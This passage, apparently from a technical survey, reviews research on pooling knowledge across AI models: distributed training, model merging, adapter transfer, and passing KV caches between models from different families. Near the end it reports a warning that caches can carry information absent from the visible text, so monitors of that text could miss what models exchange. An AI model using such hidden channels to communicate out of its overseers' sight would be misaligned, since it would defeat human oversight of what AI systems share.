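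The result for 128 copies may not apply directly to pooled learning, because Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed amount of experience among more learners. They kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens, so each of the 128 copies trained on only about 4,100 tokens a step, or two passages of text. In Steinhardt's and Patel's scenarios, each extra copy brings its own experience, so its update would be less noisy than in this experiment.

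A better way of combining the updates recovered much of the lost performance. The average change to a matrix of weights can be broken down into directions of different strengths, and a few tend to dominate. When Horoi and colleagues gave all the directions equal strength, the loss with 128 copies fell from 3.355 to 3.160. Nearly all of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. The timing of exchanges also matters. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), a system that chose when to synchronise reached a loss of 2.7842 with 73 exchanges, while ordinary DiLoCo reached 2.8020 with 100. Data-parallel training reached a lower loss than either, at 2.7233.

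Copies don't have to wait for one another either. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight groups of machines, each running at its own pace. The model averaged 69.8 on seven text tests, against 70.1 for data-parallel training. In a smaller experiment on machines of different speeds, a central program accepted each copy's update as soon as it arrived, often without combining it with others. One copy's update is a poor guide to what all of them have learned, and the average on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more copies brought it back to 37.0.

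In the largest of these experiments, *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join or leave during training, and they combined their updates every 30 steps. After about 1.1 trillion tokens, the model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, scoring 80.6 per cent to Llama 2's 84.3. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, and the two models' data and training methods also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much training over the internet affected performance.

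To save bandwidth, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and kept the rest to add to later rounds. One update for 72 billion weights still came to about 2 gigabytes. In 30 steps each participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens, which take up at most 27 megabytes, so the update was more than 70 times as large as the text it came from. Sharing the update instead of the text saves the other participants the computing power they would need to learn from that text themselves.

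In all these experiments, the copies were trained on parts of the same body of text, with the same goal. The port and the museum use their models for different purposes, and their copies may run separately for months before their weights are combined.

### Merging copies that have learned different skills

A round of DiLoCo without momentum is mathematically a way of merging models, as Horoi and colleagues point out. The usual method of merging copies that have learned different skills does the same thing once, after a much longer separation. A developer subtracts the starting weights from each copy's fine-tuned weights to get its task vector, then adds the task vectors back to the starting weights:

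merged weights = starting weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

Here λ is a number the developer tunes. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.56 in the port's copy and 0.47 in the museum's, so the task vectors contain +0.06 and −0.03 for it. If λ is 1, the merged weight is 0.53. If λ is ½, it is 0.515, the plain average of the two copies. Either way, the merged model has to perform the port's task with a lower weight than the port's copy was trained to use, and the museum's task with a higher one, a problem researchers call interference.

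In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average models trained for the same task from the same starting weights but with different settings. Later that year, Branch-Train-Merge trained copies of one language model on different kinds of text and then combined them. Ilharco and colleagues then introduced task vectors and showed that adding them could combine tasks. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), this turned a rule of thumb for averaging saved versions of a model into a principled way of combining knowledge.

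Averaging works because models fine-tuned from one starting point tend to stay in the same region of low loss, where the points between them also have low loss. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that longer training can make the merged model worse. Language specialists averaged 78.2 per cent on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 81.9 per cent after 2,048. But models merged from the longer-trained specialists were at least 2.4 per cent less accurate than those merged from the shorter-trained ones, with every merging method tested. A company that wanted to merge what its copies had learned might do better to merge them often, before their weights drift too far apart.

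### How much of each skill survives

The most encouraging figures come from Command A, a commercial 111-billion-parameter model that the Canadian developer Cohere built partly by merging specialist models. *Command A* (2025) reports that simple linear merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8 per cent compared with the specialists. The great majority of scores stayed within 2.5 per cent of the best specialist's. Merging preserved coding ability least well.

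Smaller models generally lose more when merged. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) merged specialists in seven language tasks, all trained from T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. Models merged by standard methods, including adding task vectors, were clearly less accurate than the specialists. The paper's own method, designed to recover the specialists' abilities from the merged model, kept 97.5 per cent of their accuracy on average.

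*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared merging methods more systematically. It started with eight versions of Llama and Gemma, open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Training each version separately in five areas (following instructions, mathematics, several languages, coding and safety) produced 40 specialists. Merging worked better when the base model was stronger. Some of the best results came from finding the small part of each task vector that mattered and transferring only that part. But when the skills didn't conflict and the training was reasonably balanced, a single model trained on all five areas still did better in those areas. Merging can also fail when the models share an ancestor. *MergeBench* cites a case in which merging CodeLlama with Llama 2 Chat, both descended from Llama 2, severely damaged performance.

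Researchers usually prepare specialist models for merging experiments. Merging looks less promising for models that people have fine-tuned for their own purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged such models and found that adding task vectors worked best, but generally improved the average score by less than 1 per cent. Fewer than half of the fine-tuned models beat their base model before merging, so many had little improvement to combine.

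Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how the results change with model size and the number of specialists. They trained nine specialists, five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding, at each of several sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Then they merged these specialists in different combinations, making 10,866 merged models in total. Their results fit a simple formula:

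L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) ÷ (k + b)

L is the average loss of a model with N parameters merged from k specialists. L∞ is the value the loss falls towards as k grows, A sets how far above that value the loss starts, and b is a small correction. L∞ and A are generally smaller for larger models. With all nine specialists merged, the loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion. Merging five specialists gave over 85 per cent of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six gave over 90 per cent.

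These figures are averages over nine fields, and an average can improve while one skill gets worse. Wang and colleagues' mathematical theory of their formula suggests how this can happen. If k specialists have equal weight, the merged model approaches the starting model plus the average task vector as k grows. Lessons that most specialists share survive, but a lesson that only one of them learned has a weight of only 1/k in the average.

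Dilution is a serious problem when copies pool lessons about rare events by averaging their weights. If only 1,000 copies out of a million have learned to handle a rare kind of storm damage, a plain average shrinks their change to the weights to a thousandth of its size. Copies that share updates throughout training have less trouble, because a rare example keeps producing a gradient until the model has learned from it, while the gradients from familiar examples fade. A developer who merges only once would have to find the rare lesson and count it more heavily in the average, or go back to the ports' records and train on them.

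### Why independently trained networks cannot simply be averaged

Between independently trained networks, averaging can fail completely even if the networks compute exactly the same function.

Network A has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit is a rectified unit, which multiplies the input by a hidden weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the two results by its output weights and adds them. A's hidden weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are 1 and 2. For an input of 3, the hidden units produce 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For an input of −3, they produce 0 and 3, so the output is 6. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order.

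| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1, −1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |

A and B give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero, because its hidden weights are both zero. Swapping B's units before averaging produces a network that computes the original function. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead of their weights would also work, but the developer would have to run both networks for every input.

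A program can find the right order by comparing weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes the standard approach, which is to choose the order that makes the two sets of weights most alike. The program measures likeness by multiplying each weight in one network by its counterpart in the other and adding up the products. For A and B, the total is 2 with B's units in their original order and 7 after the swap, so the program chooses the swap.

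The search is much harder for larger networks. Ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders. Reordering one layer also changes the order of the next layer's inputs, so programs usually match one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed. Independently trained networks rarely have exactly the same units, so a program can only pair the most similar ones.

*Git Re-Basin*, which Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, tested this on real networks. It found linear mode connectivity between independently trained networks, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between one network's weights and the other's. According to *BUMP* (2026), the networks had to use layer normalisation, a way of rescaling their internal numbers, and had to be 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with another kind of normalisation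 and to networks with none. *BUMP* credits the first demonstration for transformers to Theus and colleagues, whose *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allows a broader range of rearrangements than reordering units.

The same toy network shows why reordering may not be enough. Doubling A's hidden weights and halving its output weights does not change the function it computes. But averaging this version with the original gives hidden weights of 1.5 and −1.5 and output weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Every output is then 12.5 per cent too large, even though the units were already in the right order.

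If both networks learned the same task, a low loss halfway between their weights also shows only that the weights can be made compatible. A harder test would be to combine a skill that only one network has with a skill that only the other has, and even related models lose some performance when developers try this.

### Moving adapters between base models

A developer who wants to move only one skill can store it in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model's weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A full change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the thin tables are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so they contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer.

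Any copy of the base model can load the adapter and gain the skill immediately. But on a different base model, the adapter changes weights it wasn't trained to work with. If the port's developers replace Qwen3-8B with a newer model, they may have to retrain their late-departure adapter.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* uses unit matching to transfer a task vector to a newer version of the base model. As *GRAFT* (2026) describes it, Trans-LoRA trains a new adapter on the new base model, using the old model and adapter as a teacher. It starts with a few examples of the task and generates the rest. This avoids matching weights but requires new training for each transfer.

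*LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to amplifying or weakening features that the base model already has, so that a program can later transfer the adapter to another model without further training. In one demonstration, researchers moved the visual style "BlueFire" from one image generator to a closely related one. The second generator reproduced the style with this adapter, but not with an ordinary transferred one. A style may be easier to transfer than a skill that needs multi-step reasoning, since a style mostly adjusts things the generator can already draw.

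*Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports strong transfer of ordinary adapters among Qwen, Llama and Gemma, language models from three different companies, without training or the original data. The method finds the main directions in each base model's weights, aligns them and translates the adapter from one set to the other. If other groups confirm this for difficult skills, it would be direct evidence against the view that only related models can exchange what their weights have learned. But the method can't transfer any part of a skill that relies on a feature the new model lacks.

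*GRAFT* uses another model's adapter as the starting point for training on the new task, which requires the developer to have data for that task. The old adapter only has to reduce the amount of training needed, so an imperfect translation does less harm.

### Networks that write adapters from a document

Training an adapter normally takes many steps, but a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce one in a single pass. Charakorn and colleagues built a hypernetwork called Doc-to-LoRA in February 2026. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) explains that the base model first reads a document and computes hidden states for its tokens. The hypernetwork compresses these into a smaller set of numbers, which it turns into a pair of thin tables for each layer. An engineer loads the resulting adapter into the base model,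 which should then answer questions as though the document were in its prompt.

With such a hypernetwork, the port could turn a notice about pier changes into an adapter and give the adapter to every copy of its model. The copies would still have the information after their KV caches were cleared. The developer has to train the hypernetwork first, and it works only with the base model it was trained for, but adding each new document then takes little compute.

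An adapter can take up much less memory than a KV cache. A rank-8 adapter that changes one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in each of 36 layers takes up about 4.7 megabytes at 16 bits per number, the same as Qwen3-8B's KV cache for 32 tokens. The cache for a 10,000-token document would be over 300 times as large. The document's text contains at most about 172,000 bits and the adapter can hold nearly 38 million, so storage capacity is unlikely to limit how much the model retains. How faithfully the hypernetwork converts the document matters more, and a model using the adapter can give a plausible answer that the document doesn't support.

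Doc-to-LoRA produces each layer's part of the adapter independently. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) introduces a later design, CLIK, which produces all the layers' parts together so that one part can depend on another. *LatentSkill* (2026) produces adapters from written instructions for AI agents instead of factual documents.

A model that keeps learning would soon collect thousands of adapters. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to combine them into one adapter of fixed size. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning on different documents changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, while adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system, SHINE, changed them in much more similar directions. Combining the hypernetwork's compressed representations of the documents, then producing one adapter from the result, worked consistently better than merging finished adapters.

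All of these hypernetworks take text as input. They can let a model absorb a written page much faster, but the port's model would still have to put its skill at predicting late departures into words first, which is the step Hanson thought was hard.

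## Experiments on passing internal states between models

Suppose the enquiry desk's model has processed a long storm report, and the ticket office runs a model from a different company. If the ticket office's model could use the enquiry desk model's KV cache for the report, it could answer passengers' questions immediately, without waiting for a written summary.

### What has to be translated

Copies of one model can exchange caches as they are. For different models, an engineer has to reconcile several differences first.

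The models may have different numbers of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 and Qwen3-0.6B has 28, for example, so researchers have to decide which layer of the sender supplies which layer of the receiver. In the Cache-to-Cache method, Fu and colleagues pair the layers from last to first, which leaves the first eight layers of the larger model without a partner. The keys and values may also differ in length or number, and even when the shapes match, the numbers at a given position need not represent the same thing. A trained network usually converts the sender's keys and values into a form the receiver can use.

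Models from different companies also divide text into tokens differently. The receiver may treat "departures" as one token while the sender splits it into "depart" and "ures". Fu and colleagues' *Cache-to-Cache* keeps only the sender's token that covers more of the word, so it would lose the entry for "ures". *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the sender's tokens and aligns them with the receiver's by character position. Its average score fell by 3.2 points when the researchers substituted the Cache-to-Cache alignment. Each key encodes its token's position in the text as well as its meaning, so *Swarm Telepathy* also replaces the sender's position coding with the receiver's.

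### Cache-to-Cache

Fu and colleagues first checked whether a cache can be improved without becoming longer. They placed solved examples before each question, let a model read both, and then deleted the cache entries for the examples. Accuracy after the deletion was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent without examples and 63.4 per cent with the examples kept. The entries for the question therefore held most of the benefit, much as later entries held traces of deleted facts in the experiments by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues.

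Cache-to-Cache tries to get a similar improvement from a second model:

1. Both models read the same question, and each computes its own cache.
2. For each layer of the receiver, a trained network called a fuser combines the receiver's cache with the matching layer of the sender's.
3. The fuser turns the combination into a correction and decides how strongly to apply it to each head.
4. A gate, also set during training, switches the correction on or off for the whole layer.
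5. The receiver adds the corrections to its own cache and writes its answer.

Training adjusts only the fuser, using 500,000 examples of general instructions and replies, to make the receiver predict the right reply. The fuser has 478 million weights, about four-fifths as many as Qwen3-0.6B, the receiver in the main tests.

The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice exams. In the text condition, the receiver read the sender's written analysis of the question before answering.

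| Sender | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Text | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4 | 37.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 2.6 | 37.0 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (the receiver itself) | 37.0 | 37.0 | not reported | 46.4 |

Cache-to-Cache scored 3 to 5 points higher than sending text and was faster. On one exam with the first sender, it took 0.40 seconds per question, compared with 1.52 seconds for text. The third sender scored almost nothing by itself because it tended not to follow instructions, but its cache was still useful to the receiving model.

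In the last row, the receiver acted as its own sender, and accuracy rose by 9.5 points. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the gain was 11 points, so about 86 per cent of it didn't require a different model. That share probably comes from the fuser's training and the extra computation. The Llama 3.2 1B result is consistent with this, since that model was weaker than the receiver and still appeared to raise the receiver's score by nearly 10 points.

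Both models had received the question, so the cache gave the receiver no new text. Some of the extra 1.5 points may come from the sender's knowledge of the subject.

### Smaller adapters and untrained blends

The fuser was much larger than it needed to be. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) used the same pair of models but passed the two caches through a channel of only 128 numbers per token in each layer. Its adapter took up 39 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache. On a harder mix of exams, it averaged 31.9 per cent, compared with 29.1 for Cache-to-Cache and 23.6 for the receiver alone. A version that corrected only nine of the 28 layers took up 13 megabytes and scored 31.3.

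Those nine layers pass 1,152 numbers per token through the channel, while the receiver's own cache holds 57,344. When both models can read the exam themselves, the benefit apparently requires very little of a cache's capacity.

Rossi and colleagues also tested a case in which the sender had information the receiver lacked. They took questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs, gave one paragraph to each of two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, and added four irrelevant paragraphs to each. The adapter condensed the sender's cache into one key and one value per head, and used these to correct the receiver's cache.

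| What the receiver had | Overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Exact answers (per cent) | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 24.6 | 14.5 | 14 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 30.0 | 16.8 | 18 ms |
| Its own five and up to 200 tokens of text from the sender | 32.7 | 20.5 | 410 ms |
| Its own five and the sender's condensed cache | 35.1 | 25.3 | 48 ms |

This method transferred text that only the sender had read, and it was more than eight times as fast as a written message. It was also suspiciously more accurate than giving the receiver all ten paragraphs. Rossi and colleagues had trained the adapter on thousands of similar questions, so it may have helped the receiver phrase its answers as well as passing on what the other copy had read.

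The simplest approach is to use no adapter. Khare took pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape and mixed each number in the sender's cache with its counterpart in the receiver's. Qwen3-4B answered 86.6 per cent of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a science exam, when its cache was mixed equally with Qwen3-8B's, compared with 78.0 per cent by itself and 83.8 per cent with a written hint. Qwen3-8B scored 85.0 per cent.

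Khare's headline scores use the best mixture for each exam, which favours the method, but for this pair an equal mix also beat both models on all four exams. It beat Qwen3-8B by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. Since both models have to read the question, a port that already had the larger model running could get almost the same accuracy by letting that model answer alone.

The equal mix also lowered the receiver's score on ARC-Challenge, another science exam, from 52.7 to 39.0 per cent when Qwen3-1.7B sent its cache to Qwen3-0.6B. A mixture with only a fifth of the sender's cache raised the score to 61.1 per cent. As with Cache-to-Cache, both models had processed the same questions.

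### Translators between model families

A receiver saves more work if it doesn't have to read the text at all. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translated caches among Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 or 4 billion weights. They used several translators and a network that chose which of them should handle each token. They trained the system so that the receiver's later layers would compute what they would have if the receiver had read the text itself.

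On exams about passages, the receivers averaged 57.6 per cent with translated caches, or 95 per cent of what they scored by reading. The best rival method, which sends the activations of the sender's last layer instead of a cache, averaged 39.1 per cent. The caches carried the sender's reading of a passage. But according to Alabdulkareem and colleagues, the receiver must still process the text, so the ticket office's model would still have to read the storm report.

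Lee and colleagues identify two reasons why translation is difficult. Small errors in entries translated into early layers can grow as they pass through later layers, while errors in late layers have few layers left to correct them. They got the best results in the middle layers when they translated GPT-2's cache for GPT-2 itself, six layers at a time.

*Swarm Telepathy* is the most ambitious of the 2026 systems, because its receiver reads only the question, not the document. A translator of about 300 million weights produces the receiver's whole cache from the sender's. The translator first learns to imitate the cache the receiver would have made, then to produce caches that lead the receiver to correct answers. When Alabdulkareem and colleagues left out either training stage, the average score fell by about 37 points.

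The translator, however, also takes the document's tokens as input, looked up in the receiver's own dictionary of token meanings, and adds information from the sender's cache. A network of this size can do some of the reading itself, so we can't attribute everything that reaches the receiver to the sender. The translator is still much faster than a full reading. It took 22 milliseconds for a document of 4,000 tokens, while Llama 3 8B took 210 milliseconds to read the text.

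The system worked across ten pairs of models from different families. Each receiver averaged between 92 and 143 per cent of the score it got by reading the text itself. The figures above 100 per cent may partly reflect the translator's training, which included examples from nine of the 17 benchmarks. With a cache from Qwen3-4B, Llama 3 8B averaged 65.1 on those nine, compared with 63.3 when it read the text itself. On the other eight, it averaged 66.0 with the cache and 69.9 without it.

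One result is hard to explain as transfer. SmolLM3 3B's score on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, rose from 11.5 to 43.3 when it received a cache from Granite 3.3 8B. But Granite itself scored only 24.4. Granite can't have passed on an ability it didn't show, so the translator had probably learned from its training examples what a good answer to this test looks like.

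Alabdulkareem and colleagues also compared compressed caches with written summaries of about the same length in tokens, using Qwen3-4B as the sender and Llama 3 8B as the receiver. On seven sets of questions about documents, Llama averaged 42.9 with the summaries, 57.8 with the compressed caches, and about 63.6 when it read the full documents. The sender wrote its summaries without access to the questions, so they could omit details needed for the answers. A compressed cache therefore works better than a summary of similar length, but sending the full document works better still if there is time for the receiver to process it.

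### Specialist knowledge and vision

Two tests in *Swarm Telepathy* go beyond passing on a document. In the first, Qwen3-4B read exam questions in Chinese and sent its cache to Llama 3 8B, which is much weaker in Chinese. Llama's accuracy over 67 subjects rose from 51.2 to 65.1 per cent, closing three-quarters of the gap to Qwen's 69.7. The translator that converted the cache for Llama had trained only on English text.

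There is a simpler explanation for this result than the transfer of specialist knowledge that Alabdulkareem and colleagues describe. Qwen had processed the entire question, including the four possible answers, before sending its cache, so its activations may already have favoured one of them. Llama could have picked up that preference without receiving any of the knowledge behind it.

The results with a larger sender are consistent with this. When Qwen3-32B sent its cache to Llama 3 8B, Llama's score rose from 62.2 to 77.0 on MMLU and from 60.0 to 71.0 on medical questions, both multiple-choice exams. On two sets of mathematics problems that Llama had to work through in writing, its score fell from 75.2 to 66.8 and from 28.4 to 19.2. The larger model is presumably better at mathematics, but that advantage didn't transfer to Llama. The second set requires an answer format that the translator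 hadn't trained on, but the first doesn't.

Hiding the question from the sender would help test whether the cache carries knowledge or only an answer. Qwen would read only the title of a Chinese poem and send its cache to Llama, which would then be asked who wrote the poem. If Llama could answer this, and a dozen other questions about the poem that it normally gets wrong, the cache would have carried knowledge. Alabdulkareem and colleagues report no such test.

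The vision test is closer to this design. A Gemma 3 model with image input processed a picture and wrote a short caption. The researchers then passed only the caption's cache entries to a text-only model, which answered a question about the picture. Because the sender had processed the image before the caption, the caption's entries could hold details that the words left out. The table compares this method with giving the receiver the caption as text. The first three score columns are averages over five general tests, and the last three are averages over two tests that depend on small print and fine detail.

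| Sender → receiver | General: text | General: cache | General: sender alone | Detail: text | Detail: cache | Detail: sender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → Granite 3.3 8B | 21.1 | 41.6 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B → Llama 3 8B | 13.3 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B → Qwen3-4B | 29.1 | 34.2 | 27.9 | 38.7 | 29.0 | 62.2 |

On the general tests, the text-only receivers did better than the models that had seen the pictures. Part of the reason may be how the tests count answers. The larger Gemma scored lower than the smaller one, which suggests that the scores partly depend on whether a model answers in the expected form. When the smaller Gemma received its own caption's cache through a translator, its score rose from 34.2 to 37.4, so training the translator helped even with no other model involved. A more direct check would be to send the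 same caption's cache from a sender that hadn't seen the picture.

On the detailed tests, the receivers scored far below the senders, and for the third pair the cache did worse than the plain caption. We would expect this if a caption's cache entries can hold a general impression of a picture but not details such as a page of small print. The experiment is good evidence that a cache can carry something absent from the text, and that a model from another company can use it. But the receivers did not gain the ability to process images themselves, and each still needs Gemma to process every new picture.

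### Why a nearly correct cache can fail

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*. They argue that a model with fixed weights can read a substitute cache only if it is very close to the one the model would have made itself.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 200 questions about short passages. The sender read the whole passage, while the reader had the same passage with the answer blanked out. The reader found the answer 18.0 per cent of the time with its own cache of the blanked passage, because it could sometimes guess. When it read the full passage, it found the answer 66.5 per cent of the time. A successful transfer should raise the reader's score from 18.0 per cent towards 66.5 per cent.

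Deng and colleagues tried eight ways of producing a replacement cache, including trained networks and a search through 6,000 real keys that the reader had computed for other passages. None scored above 20.0 per cent, and most scored close to zero, which is worse than sending nothing.

Similarity was a poor guide to whether a cache would work. Researchers often measure similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When Deng and colleagues added random noise to the reader's own cache until the cosine was 0.995, accuracy fell from 18.0 to 0.5 per cent. A blend that included the cache of the full passage had a slightly lower cosine, 0.9949, but raised accuracy to 44.5 per cent. Adding noise to only the first of the 28 layers cut accuracy on the full passage from 66.5 to 3.0 per cent.

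Deng and colleagues attribute this fragility to the way keys compete for attention. Suppose a passenger asks where the night ferry leaves from, and the model scores the key for the correct pier, "7", at 6 and the key for an irrelevant "9" at 5. The standard formula, softmax, gives each token attention in proportion to e raised to its score, so the "7" gets 73 per cent of the attention the two share. If small translation errors in the keys lower the first score to 5.3 and raise the second to 5.7, the "7" gets only 40 per cent, and the model is more likely to send the passenger to the wrong pier. A model makes thousands of these comparisons while reading even a short passage.

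This explanation implies that errors in keys should do more damage than errors in values, because values don't affect which token wins. When Deng and colleagues tested this, corrupting 13 of every 256 numbers in the values made no measurable difference, while the same damage to the keys cut accuracy to 1.8 per cent. They also expect activations to tolerate more error than caches, because the receiver can process activations before any tokens compete. In their early experiments, a model could still use activations at a cosine of about 0.90, but they have not yet made a controlled comparison.

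The reader did much better when it kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's. Accuracy was 55.5 per cent without training. Training an adapter on the reader raised this to 69.5 per cent, about the same as reading the full passage. With eight senders, only one of which had read the relevant passage, the trained reader scored 39.5 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent when the caches came from the wrong passages. In these tests the sender was a copy of the reader. When a model from a different family supplied the cache, accuracy was between 1 and 8 per cent.

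### Whether the studies conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what happened to the receiver's own cache and whether anyone had trained a translator for that receiver.

| Test | Receiver's own cache | Translator trained for this receiver? | Score with the foreign cache | Receiver's comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, full method | Corrected | Yes | 48.0 | 37.0 |
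| Fu and colleagues, projection only | Replaced | Yes | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| Khare, Qwen3-8B to 4B, OpenBookQA | Mixed equally | No | 86.6 | 78.0 |
| Khare, Qwen3-8B to 4B, OpenBookQA | Replaced | No | 71.4 | 78.0 |
| Khare, Qwen3-4B to 8B, OpenBookQA | Replaced | No | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Alabdulkareem and colleagues, Qwen3-4B to Llama 3 8B, eight unfamiliar tests | Replaced | Yes | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Deng and colleagues, best replacement | Replaced | Not on the passage being sent | 20.0 | 18.0 |
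| Deng and colleagues, between copies | Kept alongside the sender's | No | 55.5 | 18.0 |

*Cache-to-Cache* supports Deng and colleagues. It corrects the receiver's own cache. When Fu and colleagues instead replaced that cache with a translated one, accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. *Latent Cache Flow* also corrects the receiver's cache.

*Swarm Telepathy* replaces the cache, but its translator was trained using the receiver's own caches and answers. Deng and colleagues exclude such translators from their claim and did not test one. They cite two earlier examples, by Heo and colleagues and by Dery and colleagues, that worked within a single model family. The projection-only version of Cache-to-Cache shows that training doesn't guarantee success, so the translator's design and training goal matter too. *Swarm Telepathy* did badly when its translator learned only to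 imitate the receiver's cache, which fits the finding that resembling that cache isn't enough.

Khare's result is harder to reconcile. Qwen3-4B kept most of its accuracy when its cache was replaced with Qwen3-8B's, even though nobody had trained a translator. The Qwen team distilled its smaller models from larger ones, which may have made their caches unusually compatible, but that should also be true of Qwen3-1.7B and 0.6B, where replacement reduced accuracy to chance. The test was also easier, because the receiver only had to choose among a few letters after the sender had read the question and the options, whereas Deng and colleagues required it to find a particular word in a passage.

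Deng and colleagues' main experiments used one small model and one kind of question, and they acknowledge that tasks which depend on many tokens may be less fragile. But their blanked-out passages test transfer better than most of the other experiments do, because the receiver can't succeed without something that only the sender has read. *Swarm Telepathy* nearly meets this condition, since it hides the document from the receiver but shows it to the translator. Researchers could settle whether the answer comes from the sender's cache by giving the translator the passage with the answer blanked out, together with the cache of a sender that had read the original.

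### What remains when the context is cleared

None of these experiments passed on a lasting skill. When the ticket office clears its model's context, the model loses the information it got from the other model's cache about the storm report. The trained translator remains, but it has learned only how to convert caches, along with any tendencies it picked up from its training questions.

The port could save the translated cache and reload it the next day, or it could save the report itself, which takes up far less space and works with any model. A saved cache works only with the weights it was made for. Deng and colleagues note that when models fine-tuned from the same starting point share caches, as in the system DroidSpeak, the receiver still has to recompute some of the layers. If the port retrained its model every night on the day's experience, it might have to do some of this recomputation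 for every stored cache.

*Swarm Telepathy* trains a separate translator for each direction between each pair of models, so ten different models would need 90. If every model could translate into and out of a common internal language, 20 would be enough. Alabdulkareem and colleagues suggest this as future work. They also warn that a cache may contain information that isn't in the accompanying text, so people who monitor the text could miss some of what the models exchange.

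### How alike independently trained models are

Translating internal states between models can work only if models that started from different random weights have something in common. Researchers have tested this by model stitching, in which they join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a small trained layer between them. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak showed that image-recognition networks trained in very different ways could often be joined like this with little loss of accuracy. In 2023 Moschella and colleagues described each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items. These similarities can match across networks, so that both represent a ferry as more like a canoe than a cathedral, even when every individual number in their internal states differs.

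In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on the same world come to represent it in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. The next year, Jha and colleagues translated between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers, without using any passage they knew both models had processed. They needed only the overall pattern of similarities among the embeddings, whereas Yudkowsky's two AIs had to look at the same apple before they could establish that they meant the same thing.

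The evidence has weaknesses. A stitching layer learns from examples, so a successful join may partly reflect what the layer learned, as with the fuser that helped a model communicate with itself. Huh and colleagues measured agreement by how often two models place the same items closest together, and the best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remainder was noise or a real difference. Deng and colleagues object that similar representations aren't necessarily interchangeable. In Lee and colleagues' tests from Llama to Qwen, one method produced caches with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the receiver's own, and accuracy was 42 per cent. Another produced caches with a cosine similarity of about zero, and accuracy was 36 per cent. Qwen scored 72 per cent when it read the text itself.

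Experiments with the simplest translators show how much similarity between models helps. Heo and colleagues' method converts caches with a fixed weighted sum. Alabdulkareem and colleagues adapted it and sent caches from Qwen3-4B to three receiving models.

| Receiver | Weighted sum | *Swarm Telepathy* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (same family) | 59.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2 7B (earlier generation) | 41.0 | 68.1 |
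| Llama 3 8B (different company) | 30.5 | 63.5 |

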